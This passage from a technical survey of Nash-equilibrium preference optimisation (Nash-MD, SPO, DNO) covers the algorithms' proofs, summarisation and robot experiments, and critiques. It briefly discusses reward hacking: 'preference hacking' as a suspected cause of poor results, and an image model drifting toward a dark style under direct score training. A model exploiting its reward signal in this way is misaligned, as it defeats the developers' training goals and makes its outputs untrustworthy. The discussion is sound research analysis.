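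The other is a standard result about mirror descent, applied to the step from π^μ to π_next. The 1/2 in it is the mixture's win rate against itself:

KL(π* ‖ π_next) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π^μ) + η · ( 1/2 − P(π* ≻ π^μ) ) + 2η²

Substituting the first inequality into the second brings the win rate and the two penalties together, and they add up to the regularized preference:

KL(π* ‖ π_next) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π) + η · ( 1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π^μ) ) + 2η²

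Because π* is the equilibrium, it gets at least 1/2 against any opponent, so the middle term is at most zero and can be dropped. Playing against the mixture π^μ helps here because the penalty KL(π^μ ‖ μ) in the first inequality is the term that the regularized game adds to π*'s payoff when its opponent is π^μ. The terms would not match if the opponent were π.

To make the error vanish, the step size has to shrink. Munos and colleagues set it to 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t, counting from zero, and show by induction that

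KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ² · (T + 1) )

The bound applies to the last policy and doesn't depend on the number of possible responses or the smallest probability that μ assigns to any of them. Dependence on either would make the bound useless for a language model. The bound also doesn't depend on the starting policy, because at t = 0 the product ητ equals 1 and the mixture is μ.

The factor 1/τ² makes the bound weak when τ is small. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their experiments, which makes the bound 125,000/(T + 1). The equilibrium is never further than 1/(2τ) = 62.5 from μ, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in win rate. A policy that never left μ would therefore satisfy the bound for roughly the first 2,000 steps. After 10,000 steps the bound is still 12.5, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 1.25 million steps. Actual progress may be much faster, as it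 was in the three-response example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

With a fixed step size, applying the one-step inequality repeatedly gives a bound that levels off at 2η/τ instead of zero. At least part of this error is real, because a policy that Nash-MD leaves unchanged must satisfy π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π^μ) / τ ), which has the mixture π^μ where the equilibrium formula has the policy itself. In the A–B–C example with η = 1 and τ = 0.5, this fixed point differs from π*, though by no more than one percentage point for each response. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD likewise approached the equilibrium quickly and then stalled at a residual error. Ordinary mirror descent may do better. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a one-step bound for it without any added error, provided the step size is small enough.

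This analysis treats the policy as a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for every response, and assumes that the exact win rate of each response is available. Neither assumption holds when training a neural network. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the objective is not convex in a network's parameters, so training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium without further assumptions.

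### Nash-MD-PG and Nash-EMA-PG

The version for language models is Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient. At each step the current policy writes a response y to a prompt x, an opponent policy writes y′, and the preference model compares them. Training then moves the network's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y | x) · ( P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ · log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) )

A response that wins more than half the time becomes more likely, unless the policy's probability for it is already so far above μ's that the penalty outweighs the win. Subtracting 1/2 leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes individual estimates less noisy. If annotators are available during training, their choice (1 or 0) can replace the preference model's probability, which removes any bias that model introduces.

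The opponent is again a geometric mixture, with weight 1 − β on the current policy and β on the reference policy μ. This β is a mixing weight, not the RLHF penalty of the same name. The policy plays against itself when β = 0, and against μ when β = 1, as in IPO with μ as the fixed opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* describes the values in between as a trade-off between the robustness of an equilibrium and the possible benefit of staying near the original data.

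Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step before updating the opponent, whereas Nash-MD solves its maximization exactly. Nash-MD-PG also measures the penalty from μ instead of from the mixture, but this makes little difference because the gradients of the two penalties point the same way at the start of each step.

The mixing weight departs further from the theorem. In the theorem it equals ητ, which shrinks as 2/(t + 2) and reaches 0.125 after 14 steps. In Nash-MD-PG it is a separate constant, β. If training converges, the policy must be the best regularized reply to its opponent. When β is above zero, that opponent is still partly μ, so the fixed point is not the regularized equilibrium. Pure self-play would have the right fixed point, but Munos and colleagues don't expect it to converge there because it may cycle. They suggest letting β decay toward zero as future work.

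Sampling complete responses directly from the geometric mixture is infeasible because it requires multiplying the two models' probabilities for each response and then normalizing over all possible responses. An ordinary average of two policies is easier to sample from, since one can pick a model at random according to the weights and let it write the whole response. The paper's method, described in Appendix F, therefore mixes the models one token at a time. For each next token, both networks compute their logits (the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities), and the program averages them with weights 1 − β and β and samples from the result.

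Multiplying these token mixtures together gives a different distribution from mixing whole responses. Take two models that each open with "a" or "b" half the time. After "a" they continue identically. After "b" there are two possible continuations, and one model gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives 10% and 90%. With β = 0.5, the geometric mixture of whole responses opens with "a" 62.5% of the time, because it favours responses that are likely under both models. The token-by-token version opens with "a" 50% of the time, because its first-token probabilities don't take the later disagreement into account. Munos and colleagues left the analysis of this difference to later work. It could build up in long responses, although it should stay small while the two models remain close.

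Nash-EMA-PG uses the same gradient with a different opponent, a network whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past parameters. It is based on fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the mixture of the opponent's past plays. Averaging parameters only roughly approximates mixing the past policies, but it avoids storing them all.

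### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these algorithms on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They first fine-tuned the policy, a T5X-L model, on example summaries to produce μ. The 3-billion-parameter preference model provided the training signal, and each policy trained for 10,000 steps. After trying several values of the penalty τ, they kept 0.008 for all the game-based methods and 0.05 for an RLHF baseline with its own reward model.

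The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model than the one that supplied the preferences. It compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by each model in the left column.

| Model | Against μ | Against RLHF | Against self-play | Against best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
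| RLHF | 99.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 85.2 |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 78.9 |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 83.7 |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 80.4 |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 81.3 |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 83.9 |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 79.0 |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
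| Best response to μ (β = 1) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

The policy with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the study, though it won only 53.0% of the time against its closest rival, the policy with β = 0.375. It is the equilibrium among these 14 policies, but the theory covers every possible policy, and no one searched for a stronger opponent.

Munos and colleagues conclude that values of β from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently outperform both extremes. These values clearly beat best response, but the evidence that they beat self-play is weaker. At β = 0.25, the policy's leads over self-play and RLHF are within the margin of error. The results also go from 59.8% to 51.9% and back up to 56.1% as β rises, which suggests that chance differences between training runs explain some of the pattern. The margin of error doesn't account for these differences because it covers only the sampling of summaries.

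Best response's poor results need a different explanation from the paper's. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", meaning that the policy learned to exploit how the preference model scores μ's summaries. In that case, the policy should score very highly against μ under the training preference model. But its regularized training preference against μ was 93.3%, compared with 98.1% for self-play and 98.6% for β = 0.125. The best-response run was trained only to beat μ by this measure, so training must have stopped well short of the best response, possibly because an opponent that nearly always loses provides little information about which summaries are better. If so, part of the advantage of playing against a mixture is faster learning, which has little to do with equilibria.

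The comparison with RLHF also depends on the judge. Under the regularized training preference, β = 0.125 beat RLHF 76.9% of the time and self-play beat it 74.1%. With PaLM 2 as the judge, those win rates drop to 59.8% and 48.9%, which puts self-play about even with RLHF. The training preference favours the policies trained on it, so the PaLM 2 numbers are the better guide, although PaLM 2 is only a stand-in for human readers.

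The Nash-EMA-PG policies beat RLHF between 32% and 51% of the time. For both averaging rates, the network with averaged parameters did better than the last policy.

Munos and colleagues state that the experiment was not meant to show that any method is superior. The RLHF policy learned from a reward model and the other policies from a preference model, so differences in the quality of those two models affect the results. They also used the same settings for all the game-based methods instead of tuning each one, and say this may explain some differences from the results in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. The study is best read as showing that the approach works on a real language model and can compete with RLHF.

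Zhou and colleagues later compared Nash-MD-PG with a version of Nash-MD that uses a squared loss similar to IPO's. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on prompts about safety, and used one classifier both to supply the preferences and to judge the results. Against the reference policy, their Nash-MD won about 73% of the time and Nash-MD-PG about 55%. Their Nash-MD also beat Nash-MD-PG about 70% of the time. In their simulations with exact win rates, Nash-MD-PG converged only when the KL penalty was large. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival algorithm, and they wrote their own code for Nash-MD but took Nash-MD-PG from a public library, so differences in tuning or sampling may account for some of the gap on Gemma. Such differences are less likely to explain the simulation results, which suggest that the gradient version loses some of the stability proved for Nash-MD.

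## SPO: one policy playing against itself (January 2024)

A month after Nash-MD, Swamy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google Research posted Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPO. While Nash-MD is a specific algorithm for the regularized game, SPO can use any no-regret algorithm and aims at the equilibrium of the original game, without a KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues designed SPO for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot, so annotators compare trajectories, each of which is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. For a language model, a trajectory is a complete response.

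The paper's title calls the approach "minimaximalist". It is minimalist because it needs neither a reward model nor a second learner, and maximalist because it can handle preferences that are cyclic, noisy or non-Markovian. A non-Markovian preference depends on the trajectory as a whole and cannot be reproduced by adding up scores for individual steps.

Swamy and colleagues also claim robustness to compounding errors, which arise when a method learns only from a fixed dataset. In their example, a model fills the two blanks in "The _ orbits around the _". The data contain one comparison, in which "moon, earth" beats "moon, sun". The model usually writes "moon" first but occasionally writes "earth" by mistake. It could then fill the second blank with "earth" every time, or write "earth" after "moon" and "sun" after "earth". Both policies give the two responses in the data the same probabilities,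 so they have the same DPO loss, even though the first sometimes produces "The earth orbits around the earth". Under SPO, the model generates its own responses, so that sentence would eventually appear and lose a comparison. Swamy and colleagues concede that DPO would also largely avoid the problem if developers kept collecting fresh comparisons.

### Why one learner is enough

The proof uses margins, M(π, π′) = 2P(π ≻ π′) − 1, which range from −1 to 1. Margins are antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the players flips the sign: M(π, π′) = −M(π′, π).

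Start with two learners that run the same no-regret algorithm. In round t the first plays pₜ and the second plays qₜ. For any policy π that they might have played instead, their losses are

first learner: −M(π, qₜ)

second learner: M(pₜ, π)

Suppose the two policies are equal in some round. By antisymmetry, the second learner's loss is M(pₜ, π) = −M(π, pₜ) = −M(π, qₜ), which is the first learner's loss. Since both learners have the same loss for every π and run the same algorithm, they make the same update and are equal in the next round too. If they start equal, they therefore stay equal, although an algorithm that makes random choices must use the same random numbers for both. The second learner is redundant, so a single learner can play against its own current policy πₜ with the loss −M(π, πₜ).

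The guarantee comes from a classic argument by Freund and Schapire for two learners. In each round one player's loss is the other's gain, so the losses they incurred cancel when we add their regrets, leaving T times the duality gap of their average policies. Since the two players are identical, they have the same regret and the same average policy π̄, so the gap is 2Reg(T)/T. Swamy and colleagues therefore call π̄ a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. This is the same as the earlier self-play bound, and it holds for any no-regret algorithm.

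The argument assumes that the learner sees the loss of every policy in every round. Swamy and colleagues extend it to the case of one comparison per round. The learner draws two policies from its current mixture, compares them, and divides each one's loss by the probability of drawing it. It records a loss of zero for every policy it did not draw. These estimates are correct on average, and with some added random exploration the gap still shrinks like 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the constant grows with the number of policies, because the estimates for rarely drawn policies are very noisy.

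### A faster rate when one option dominates

A method built for cycles might waste time on problems that have none. Swamy and colleagues prove that SPO with Hedge converges faster when one policy beats every other by a margin of at least Δ and no margin among the others exceeds Δ. After T rounds the gap is then on the order of

|Π| · ln T / ( Δ · T )

where |Π| is the number of policies. The general bound falls only like 1/√T.

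The dominant policy does at least as well as every other policy against any opponent. Hedge therefore never gives another policy more probability than the dominant one, so with |Π| policies, the dominant policy's probability is always at least 1/|Π|. When the opponent plays the dominant policy, every other policy does worse than the dominant policy would. The probability of each other policy therefore shrinks relative to the dominant policy's by at least a fixed proportion per round, and soon becomes negligible.

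This bound grows in proportion to the number of policies, while the general Hedge bound grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. Ignoring logarithms, the fast rate is better only after about (|Π|/Δ)² rounds, which is too many to run if every possible response counts as a policy.

The condition on Δ is also stricter than it looks. In a Bradley–Terry model, many sets of scores fail it because the top response's lead in score over the runner-up must be at least as large as the runner-up's lead over the worst response. The condition holds with Δ = 1 if the better trajectory always wins, as in several of the robot experiments below.

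### How RLHF and DPO can miss the equilibrium

Swamy and colleagues prove with a three-response example that RLHF and DPO do not always find the minimax winner, even with a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy. Response a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The minimax winner assigns probability 5/12 to a, 5/12 to b, and 1/6 to c.

For RLHF, the proof assumes that the fitted reward is 1 for b and 0 for a and c. The optimal policy then gives a and c equal probability at any penalty strength, so it cannot be the minimax winner. But a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison would not produce those rewards. The fit depends on the average win rates, which are 35% for a, 65% for b and 50% for c, so it scores c about 0.42 above a and b about 0.42 above c. RLHF still cannot produce the minimax winner, because these scores always make a the least likely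 response, while the minimax winner makes it one of the two most likely.

DPO treats the policy's log-probabilities, relative to μ, as scores. The minimax winner gives a and b each 2.5 times the probability of c, so under DPO it predicts that each usually beats c. That prediction is right for b but wrong for a, and the logarithmic loss penalizes the wrong prediction more than it rewards the right one. Swamy and colleagues show that for every value of β the minimax winner has a higher DPO loss than the uniform policy, so minimizing the loss never produces it.

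Both arguments concern a fixed set of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues accept that RLHF or DPO may find the minimax winner on average if developers repeat the whole procedure often enough on new responses from the current policy. A reward model fitted to such data approximates each response's win rate against that policy, which is the reward that SPO uses:

rₜ(y) = average of M(y, y′) over responses y′ from πₜ

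The reward changes as the policy changes. A response that scored well by beating the model's early attempts scores about zero once the model has learned to match it. Swamy and colleagues expect SPO to do better than repeated RLHF for a given number of iterations because its opponent is always more up to date.

### The algorithm for trajectories

Hedge over whole trajectories would need a probability for every possible one. The theoretical version of SPO instead runs a separate copy of Hedge at every history, meaning everything that has happened so far in the episode. Let φ be a history, a an action, and Aₜ(φ, a) the advantage of a, which is the average final reward after taking a at φ minus the average final reward from φ, with the current policy making all later choices. The update is

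πₜ₊₁(a | φ) ∝ πₜ(a | φ) · exp( η · Aₜ(φ, a) )

This procedure, called soft policy iteration, usually needs only one copy of Hedge per state. SPO needs one per history because the final comparison may depend on anything that happened earlier.

For episodes of H steps with |𝒜| possible actions, the proof bounds the average policy's duality gap by 8H · √( ln|𝒜| / T ). For responses of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 660 million rounds, each of which requires exact advantages at every possible partial response.

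The practical version replaces the table of histories with a neural network and Hedge with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For some types of policy, the natural policy gradient makes the same update as soft policy iteration. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) approximates the natural policy gradient, while soft actor-critic (SAC) approximates soft policy iteration more directly. Swamy and colleagues used PPO for the three-option problem and SAC for the robots.

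Training keeps a queue of recent trajectories, 10 or 100 of them in the robot tasks. After each episode, the preference function compares the new trajectory with everything in the queue, and the average margin becomes its reward. The new trajectory then replaces the oldest one. This takes less computation than generating a set of opponents for every update, but the opponent is a mix of slightly older policies. SAC also reuses stored episodes whose rewards came from comparisons with even older opponents. With the queue of 100, Swamy and colleagues therefore cut its replay buffer from a million entries to 100,000.

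SPO divides the reward for a whole trajectory equally among its H time steps. This gives the learner feedback at every step without changing the best policy, because the parts add up to the original reward. Swamy and colleagues found that this sped up training considerably. They warn that it can cause problems for a critic, a network that predicts future reward from the current state, because the true reward may depend on earlier states.

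If people supply the comparisons, developers can freeze the policy while they collect a batch. The no-regret guarantee still holds if the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

The practical algorithm returns the single policy that did best on validation data, but the theorem's guarantee covers only the average of all the policies. This difference matters little when one option dominates. When preferences form a cycle, which checkpoint looks best depends on the opponent used for validation, and each checkpoint may lose to another.

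### Why prompts rule out the queue

A queue works for a robot that attempts the same task in every episode, since any recent attempt is then a fair opponent. With a language model, the queue would hold answers to other prompts, and comparing a recipe with an answer to a physics question says nothing useful about either. The version of SPO for prompts therefore samples k responses to the same prompt and rewards each by its average margin over the other k − 1:

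r(yᵢ) = (1 / (k − 1)) · sum over j ≠ i of M(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Swamy and colleagues described this version but never tested it, and they trained no language model. SPPO, which also stands for self-play preference optimization, followed in May 2024 in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. A footnote in that paper distinguishes the two methods because SPO is not about fine-tuning language models efficiently.

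The prompt version resembles group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, as a win rate does. Margins within a group sum to zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing if the win rate is the only reward. If a developer adds a second reward that depends only on the response itself, the subtraction multiplies that reward's influence by (k − 1)/k without changing the win rate's. Relative to the second reward, the win rate then counts k/(k − 1) times as much as intended, or twice as much in groups of two.

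Each win for one response in a group is a loss for another, so the average reward stays at zero however good the responses become, and developers cannot use it to monitor progress. Gao and colleagues also point out that this part of the update is a rotational field, not the gradient of any objective. No quantity therefore increases at every step of training, which is consistent with self-play's tendency to cycle when preferences are cyclic.

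Win rates can help even when preferences contain no cycles. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses them as the reward for training an image generator. In one ablation, training directly on a model's scores made the images drift toward a dark style, an instance of reward hacking. Converting the same scores into win rates within each group substantially reduced the drift. Numerical scores cannot produce a cycle, so something else must explain the improvement. One likely cause is that a win rate has a ceiling, so widening an image's lead over images it already beats adds no reward.

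### Experiments with cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with an iterative reward model on a problem with three options and on simulated robots. Functions written in code supplied all the preferences. The reward model scored each step and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to fit the total scores of trajectories to the comparisons. Unlike the reward model in standard RLHF, it kept learning from new trajectories, which made it a stronger baseline. SPO and the baseline used the same policy networks and reinforcement learning algorithm, and differed mainly in how they rewarded a trajectory.

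The three-option problem combines three groups of annotators, as in the example from Munos and colleagues, and each group has a view on only one pair of options. In the minimax winner, each option's probability equals the population share of the group with no opinion about it. Swamy and colleagues ran PPO for 50 million steps with a queue of 1,000 and measured how often the policy chose each option throughout training. SPO's choice frequencies matched the minimax winner almost exactly across various group sizes. The theorem covers this average over training, so the test provides little evidence about the final policy.

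The reward-model baseline was sensitive to its settings on this problem. With infrequent updates and little incentive to explore, it settled too early on a single arbitrary option. More frequent updates made training unstable.

The second test used Ant-v3, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat plane. The preference depends on where the robot ends up. An endpoint loses to others up to 45 degrees ahead of it around the starting point, and a more distant endpoint beats a closer one until both are more than 10 units away. No direction is best, because each loses to those just ahead of it. By symmetry, the minimax winner should spread its endpoints evenly around a circle and keep a minimum distance from the center.

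During training, the robot's endpoint traced full circles with a radius of about 10 in all ten runs. The endpoints are evenly spread only over the course of training. At any given time the policy heads in roughly one direction, so a rival policy that went slightly further around the circle would beat it. Picking the best checkpoint would not help, since every checkpoint has the same weakness.

The preference as implemented in the published code is not antisymmetric. If two endpoints are both more than 10 units out and far apart in angle, each gets 0.3 against the other, and if one lies just ahead of the other, they get 1.0 and 0.3. The payoffs do not have a constant sum, so the one-learner theorem does not strictly apply to this experiment.

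### Experiments with a true reward

The remaining experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks with known rewards. In the simplest version, the trajectory with the higher total reward always won the comparison. Across ten runs per method, SPO learned at least as quickly as the reward-model baseline, and faster on some tasks. The baseline made no meaningful progress on a task where a one-legged robot has to stand up. SPO also needed fewer comparisons, about 1 million against 2.5 million, although Swamy and colleagues did not tune either method to reduce that number.

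SPO does better here because it doesn't have to work out which steps of a trajectory led to the win. The equilibrium doesn't explain the advantage, since these preferences contain no cycles. Earlier work on reward models for robots had annotators compare short clips, which made it easier to identify the steps that mattered. The baseline here faced a harder task, with only comparisons of whole trajectories.

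To test robustness to noise, Swamy and colleagues flipped each comparison with some probability. On average, SPO tolerated a flip rate about 0.1 higher than the baseline before performance dropped. It still learned well at a flip rate of 0.3. Two independent annotators with that flip rate would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), about as often as annotators do in language-model datasets. But random flips shrink every margin by the same proportion, so they don't change which trajectory is best. The experiment therefore doesn't cover disagreement between people who want different things, which can change the best trajectory.

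In the last experiment, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the final quarter of the episode below a limit. A trajectory that broke the limit got a large penalty. The best strategy is to earn freely for three quarters of the episode and then slow down. This is hard to learn because the policy's input includes only the robot's current state, not how much time has passed. A robot that kept to the limit in every quarter would earn at most four times the limit. SPO consistently earned more than that, and the baseline never did.

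The baseline was unlikely to do well on this task because its reward model added up scores for individual steps, and no such sum can express a limit that applies only at the end. Reward models for language usually score the response as a whole, so they don't have this restriction. The result is therefore weak evidence that SPO would beat them.

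## Direct Nash Optimization (April 2024)

In theory, SPO applies a Hedge update over all possible responses, but its practical version approximates that update with reinforcement learning. Three months later, *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reinforcement learning with supervised training on batches of comparisons. The method, DNO, keeps SPO's reward, which is a response's win rate against the current policy.

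An algorithm such as PPO has to keep sampling from the policy while updating it, and it needs a running estimate of the average reward, called a baseline, because its gradients would otherwise be very noisy. In self-play the reward depends on the policy, so the policy, baseline and reward all change at once. Rosset and colleagues say this made earlier methods hard to scale up. DNO instead freezes the policy, collects a large batch of its responses, has an annotator judge them, and trains the next policy on that fixed dataset. A talk at Microsoft's *Research Forum* presented DNO as simpler to implement, with no policy gradients or "heavy reinforcement learning machinery".

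### Deriving the loss

Let rₜ(y) = P(y ≻ πₜ) be the win rate of response y against the current policy. Hedge turns πₜ into a new policy, written hₜ₊₁ here:

hₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp( η · rₜ(y) ) / Zₜ

DNO trains a network to match hₜ₊₁. (Rosset and colleagues use the letter η for the inverse of the step size. Here η is the step size, as before.) As in the derivation of DPO, one can solve the equation for the reward:

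rₜ(y) = (1/η) · log( hₜ₊₁(y) / πₜ(y) ) + (1/η) · log Zₜ

Now put any candidate policy π in the place of hₜ₊₁. The right-hand side becomes π's implicit reward, and π equals the Hedge update exactly when its implicit reward matches the win rate rₜ for every response. The Zₜ terms again cancel when one subtracts the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt:

Δ_π = (1/η) · [ log( π(y₁) / πₜ(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂) / πₜ(y₂) ) ]

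This difference should equal the difference in win rates, Δₜ = rₜ(y₁) − rₜ(y₂). DNO passes both through the logistic function and compares them with a cross-entropy loss:

L(π) = average of − σ(Δₜ) · log σ(Δ_π) − σ(−Δₜ) · log σ(−Δ_π)

For each pair, the loss is lowest when Δ_π = Δₜ. The logistic function only maps the two differences to values between 0 and 1, so the loss doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

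At the start of the A–B–C example, when the probabilities are equal, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than C's, so the target is σ(0.1) = 0.525. Fitting this target reproduces the Hedge update. The target favours A, even though C beats A 60% of the time, because A wins more often against the current policy. Once A becomes common enough, C's win rate exceeds A's and the target favours C.

The correct Δ_π for a pair of responses does not depend on where they came from, so DNO, unlike PPO, can learn from another model's answers as well as the policy's own samples.

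### What the theory guarantees

If every regression were exact, DNO would make the same updates as SPO, and the equal mixture of its policies would approach the equilibrium. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that deploying this mixture is unrealistic. An appendix adds Nash-MD's geometric mixture to get a guarantee for the last policy, but the experiments don't use this addition.

Their own theorem concerns the error of one regression. With N training pairs, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

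average over prompts of TV(πₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁)² ≤ constant · Cₜ · R² · ln( |Π| / δ ) / N

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses. |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R limits how large log( π(y) / πₜ(y) ) can be. The coverage term Cₜ compares the error in the log-ratios on pairs that the new policy and its target would generate with the error on pairs in the training data. It is large when the training data lack the responses that the new policy favours.

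This is why DNO samples mostly from the current policy. An exact update multiplies a response's probability by at most e^(η/2), so if the learned policy is close to its target, Cₜ is at most about e^η. This bound is less than 3 for a step size of η = 1, but about 22,000 for η = 10.

The theorem assumes that some policy in Π matches the Hedge update exactly (realizability) and that R is finite. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), who re-implemented DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that a neural network may not satisfy the first condition or have a small Cₜ. The theorem also covers only one round. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors of successive rounds simply to add to SPO's bound, but they don't prove it.

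The remaining guarantee is monotonic improvement. The Hedge update is the policy that maximizes

P(π ≻ πₜ) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ πₜ)

The current policy πₜ scores exactly 1/2 here, because it ties with itself and its KL divergence from itself is zero. The maximizer must score at least as much, so

P(hₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(hₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ)

Each exact update therefore beats the previous policy by a margin one can estimate from the two policies. The learned policy also beats the previous one if the regression error is smaller than that margin.

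When preferences are cyclic, a series of such improvements can lead away from the equilibrium. In the A–B–C example, if exact updates start from equal probabilities and use a step size of 10, every policy beats the one before it. But after six updates the policy answers C 91% of the time, and a rival that always answers B beats it 66% of the time, whereas no rival beats the starting policy more than 57% of the time. No rival beats an equal mixture of all seven policies more than 53% of the time, but nobody deploys the mixture.

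Monotonic improvement also applies only to the annotator's preferences on the training prompts. Tsai and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that benchmark scores will rise each round or that the model will overtake a fixed teacher.

### The practical algorithm

Rosset and colleagues ran a version called DNO-Prct, which uses GPT-4 Turbo both as the annotator and as a teacher whose answers the model can learn from. In each round, the current policy writes five responses to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo sees these alongside its own answer and gives each of the six a score of up to 6 points under a fixed rubric. A response earns points for being relevant, complete and correct, and the sixth point is for a correct answer that is also concise and shows expert knowledge.

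The program turns the scores into training pairs. The winner of a pair must have scored 5 or 6, and the loser must have scored at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner came from the model being trained. To keep the model from returning to earlier behavior, the program reuses up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that. The model trains on the pairs for at most one epoch, and the output is the policy from whichever round does best on validation data.

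Training uses the DPO loss, with the current policy πₜ as the reference. Because the reference changes every round, the penalty for moving away from it limits how much the policy can change in one round but doesn't keep the policy close to the original model μ over many rounds.

### How large margins lead to DPO

The target σ(Δₜ) in the derived loss depends on two win rates, and six candidates are too few to estimate them accurately. DNO-Prct therefore sets the target to 1 for every pair it keeps, which removes the second term and leaves the DPO loss.

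A target of 1 is impossible as the theory stands. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Δₜ is at most 1 and the target is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply both the win rates and 1/η by the same constant c. The Hedge update stays the same, because it depends only on η times the win rate, but the target becomes σ(c · Δₜ). With c = 5, two responses whose win rates differ by 0.9 have a target of 0.99, while a difference of 0.1 gives only 0.62. Raising the second target to 0.99 would require a c of about 45, and a larger c weakens the finite-sample bound. A moderate c is enough if the pairs with small margins are discarded.

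Even a target of 0.99 gives the loss for a pair a minimum, which determines how far the log-ratios should move. If the target is 1, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the two probabilities move apart, which is the weakness of DPO that led to IPO. Training for a single epoch limits the movement in practice, but then the learning rate and the number of batches determine the size of the update, rather than the derivation.

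The usual setting of β, the coefficient in the DPO loss, also implies very large steps. After rescaling, β equals c/η, so β = 0.1, one of the two values in the experiments, corresponds to a step size of 50 when c = 5. An exact update of that size in the A–B–C example would multiply the ratio of A to C by about 150 in the first round. Chen and colleagues found that large updates can make a policy oscillate when preferences are cyclic. One epoch of training is unlikely to move the policy that far, but the settings still don't match the small steps that the average-policy guarantee relies on.

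### Scores, cycles and the original aim

Direct Nash Optimization was meant to avoid reducing each response to a single score, but in practice it used GPT-4 to give each response a single score and trained on the results with DPO. The scoring conflicts with that aim more than the DPO loss does.

SPO and the theoretical DNO also give each response one number per round, but they can handle cycles because that number changes when the policy does. DPO can do the same if the comparisons are fresh, because a Bradley–Terry model fit to the current policy's own responses ranks them by their win rate against that policy. At an equilibrium, all the responses the policy gives have a win rate of one half, so the fit gives them equal scores and the policy doesn't change. This argument depends on resetting the reference each round. With a fixed reference, the regularized game's equilibrium is a stationary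 point of online DPO only under an additional condition, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

The experiments score the six candidates with a rubric, which is a bigger departure from DNO's pseudocode, where candidates are ranked by their wins in pairwise comparisons. If GPT-4 applies the rubric consistently, a response gets the same score however the policy changes, so training maximizes a fixed reward, as RLHF does. In the cyclic example, if A scored highest, the policy would move to A and stay there even though C beats A.

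Rosset and colleagues reply that they show GPT-4 the candidates side by side, which makes it a "best-effort general preference model". Their data lend this some support. As the trained model improved over three rounds, the average score of GPT-4 Turbo's own answers fell from 4.99 to 4.62 and then 4.59, as one would expect if the scores were partly relative. But each round used different prompts, and the later ones may have been harder.

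The scores also seem to be a poor substitute for win rates. In the last round, GPT-4 Turbo gave the model's responses an average score of 5.25 and its own 4.59. But when GPT-4 Turbo compared the finished model's answers with its own in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0, the model won only 25% of the time. The prompts differ, so this is a loose comparison, but it supports a warning from Tsai and colleagues that a large gap on the 0–6 scale, which the margin filter relies on, is not a calibrated gap in win rate.

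Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that DNO-Prct can be described as iterative DPO, and suggest that a carefully designed version could approach the equilibrium for any preferences. They did not test this with cyclic preferences or measure a duality gap, so their experiments show how well the training recipe works but not whether it finds an equilibrium.

### Results on Orca-2.5

Training started from Orca-2.5, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Microsoft had fine-tuned for one epoch on instructions. Most runs used about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset, split into three parts so that each round had new prompts. One run used 600,000 prompts over six rounds.

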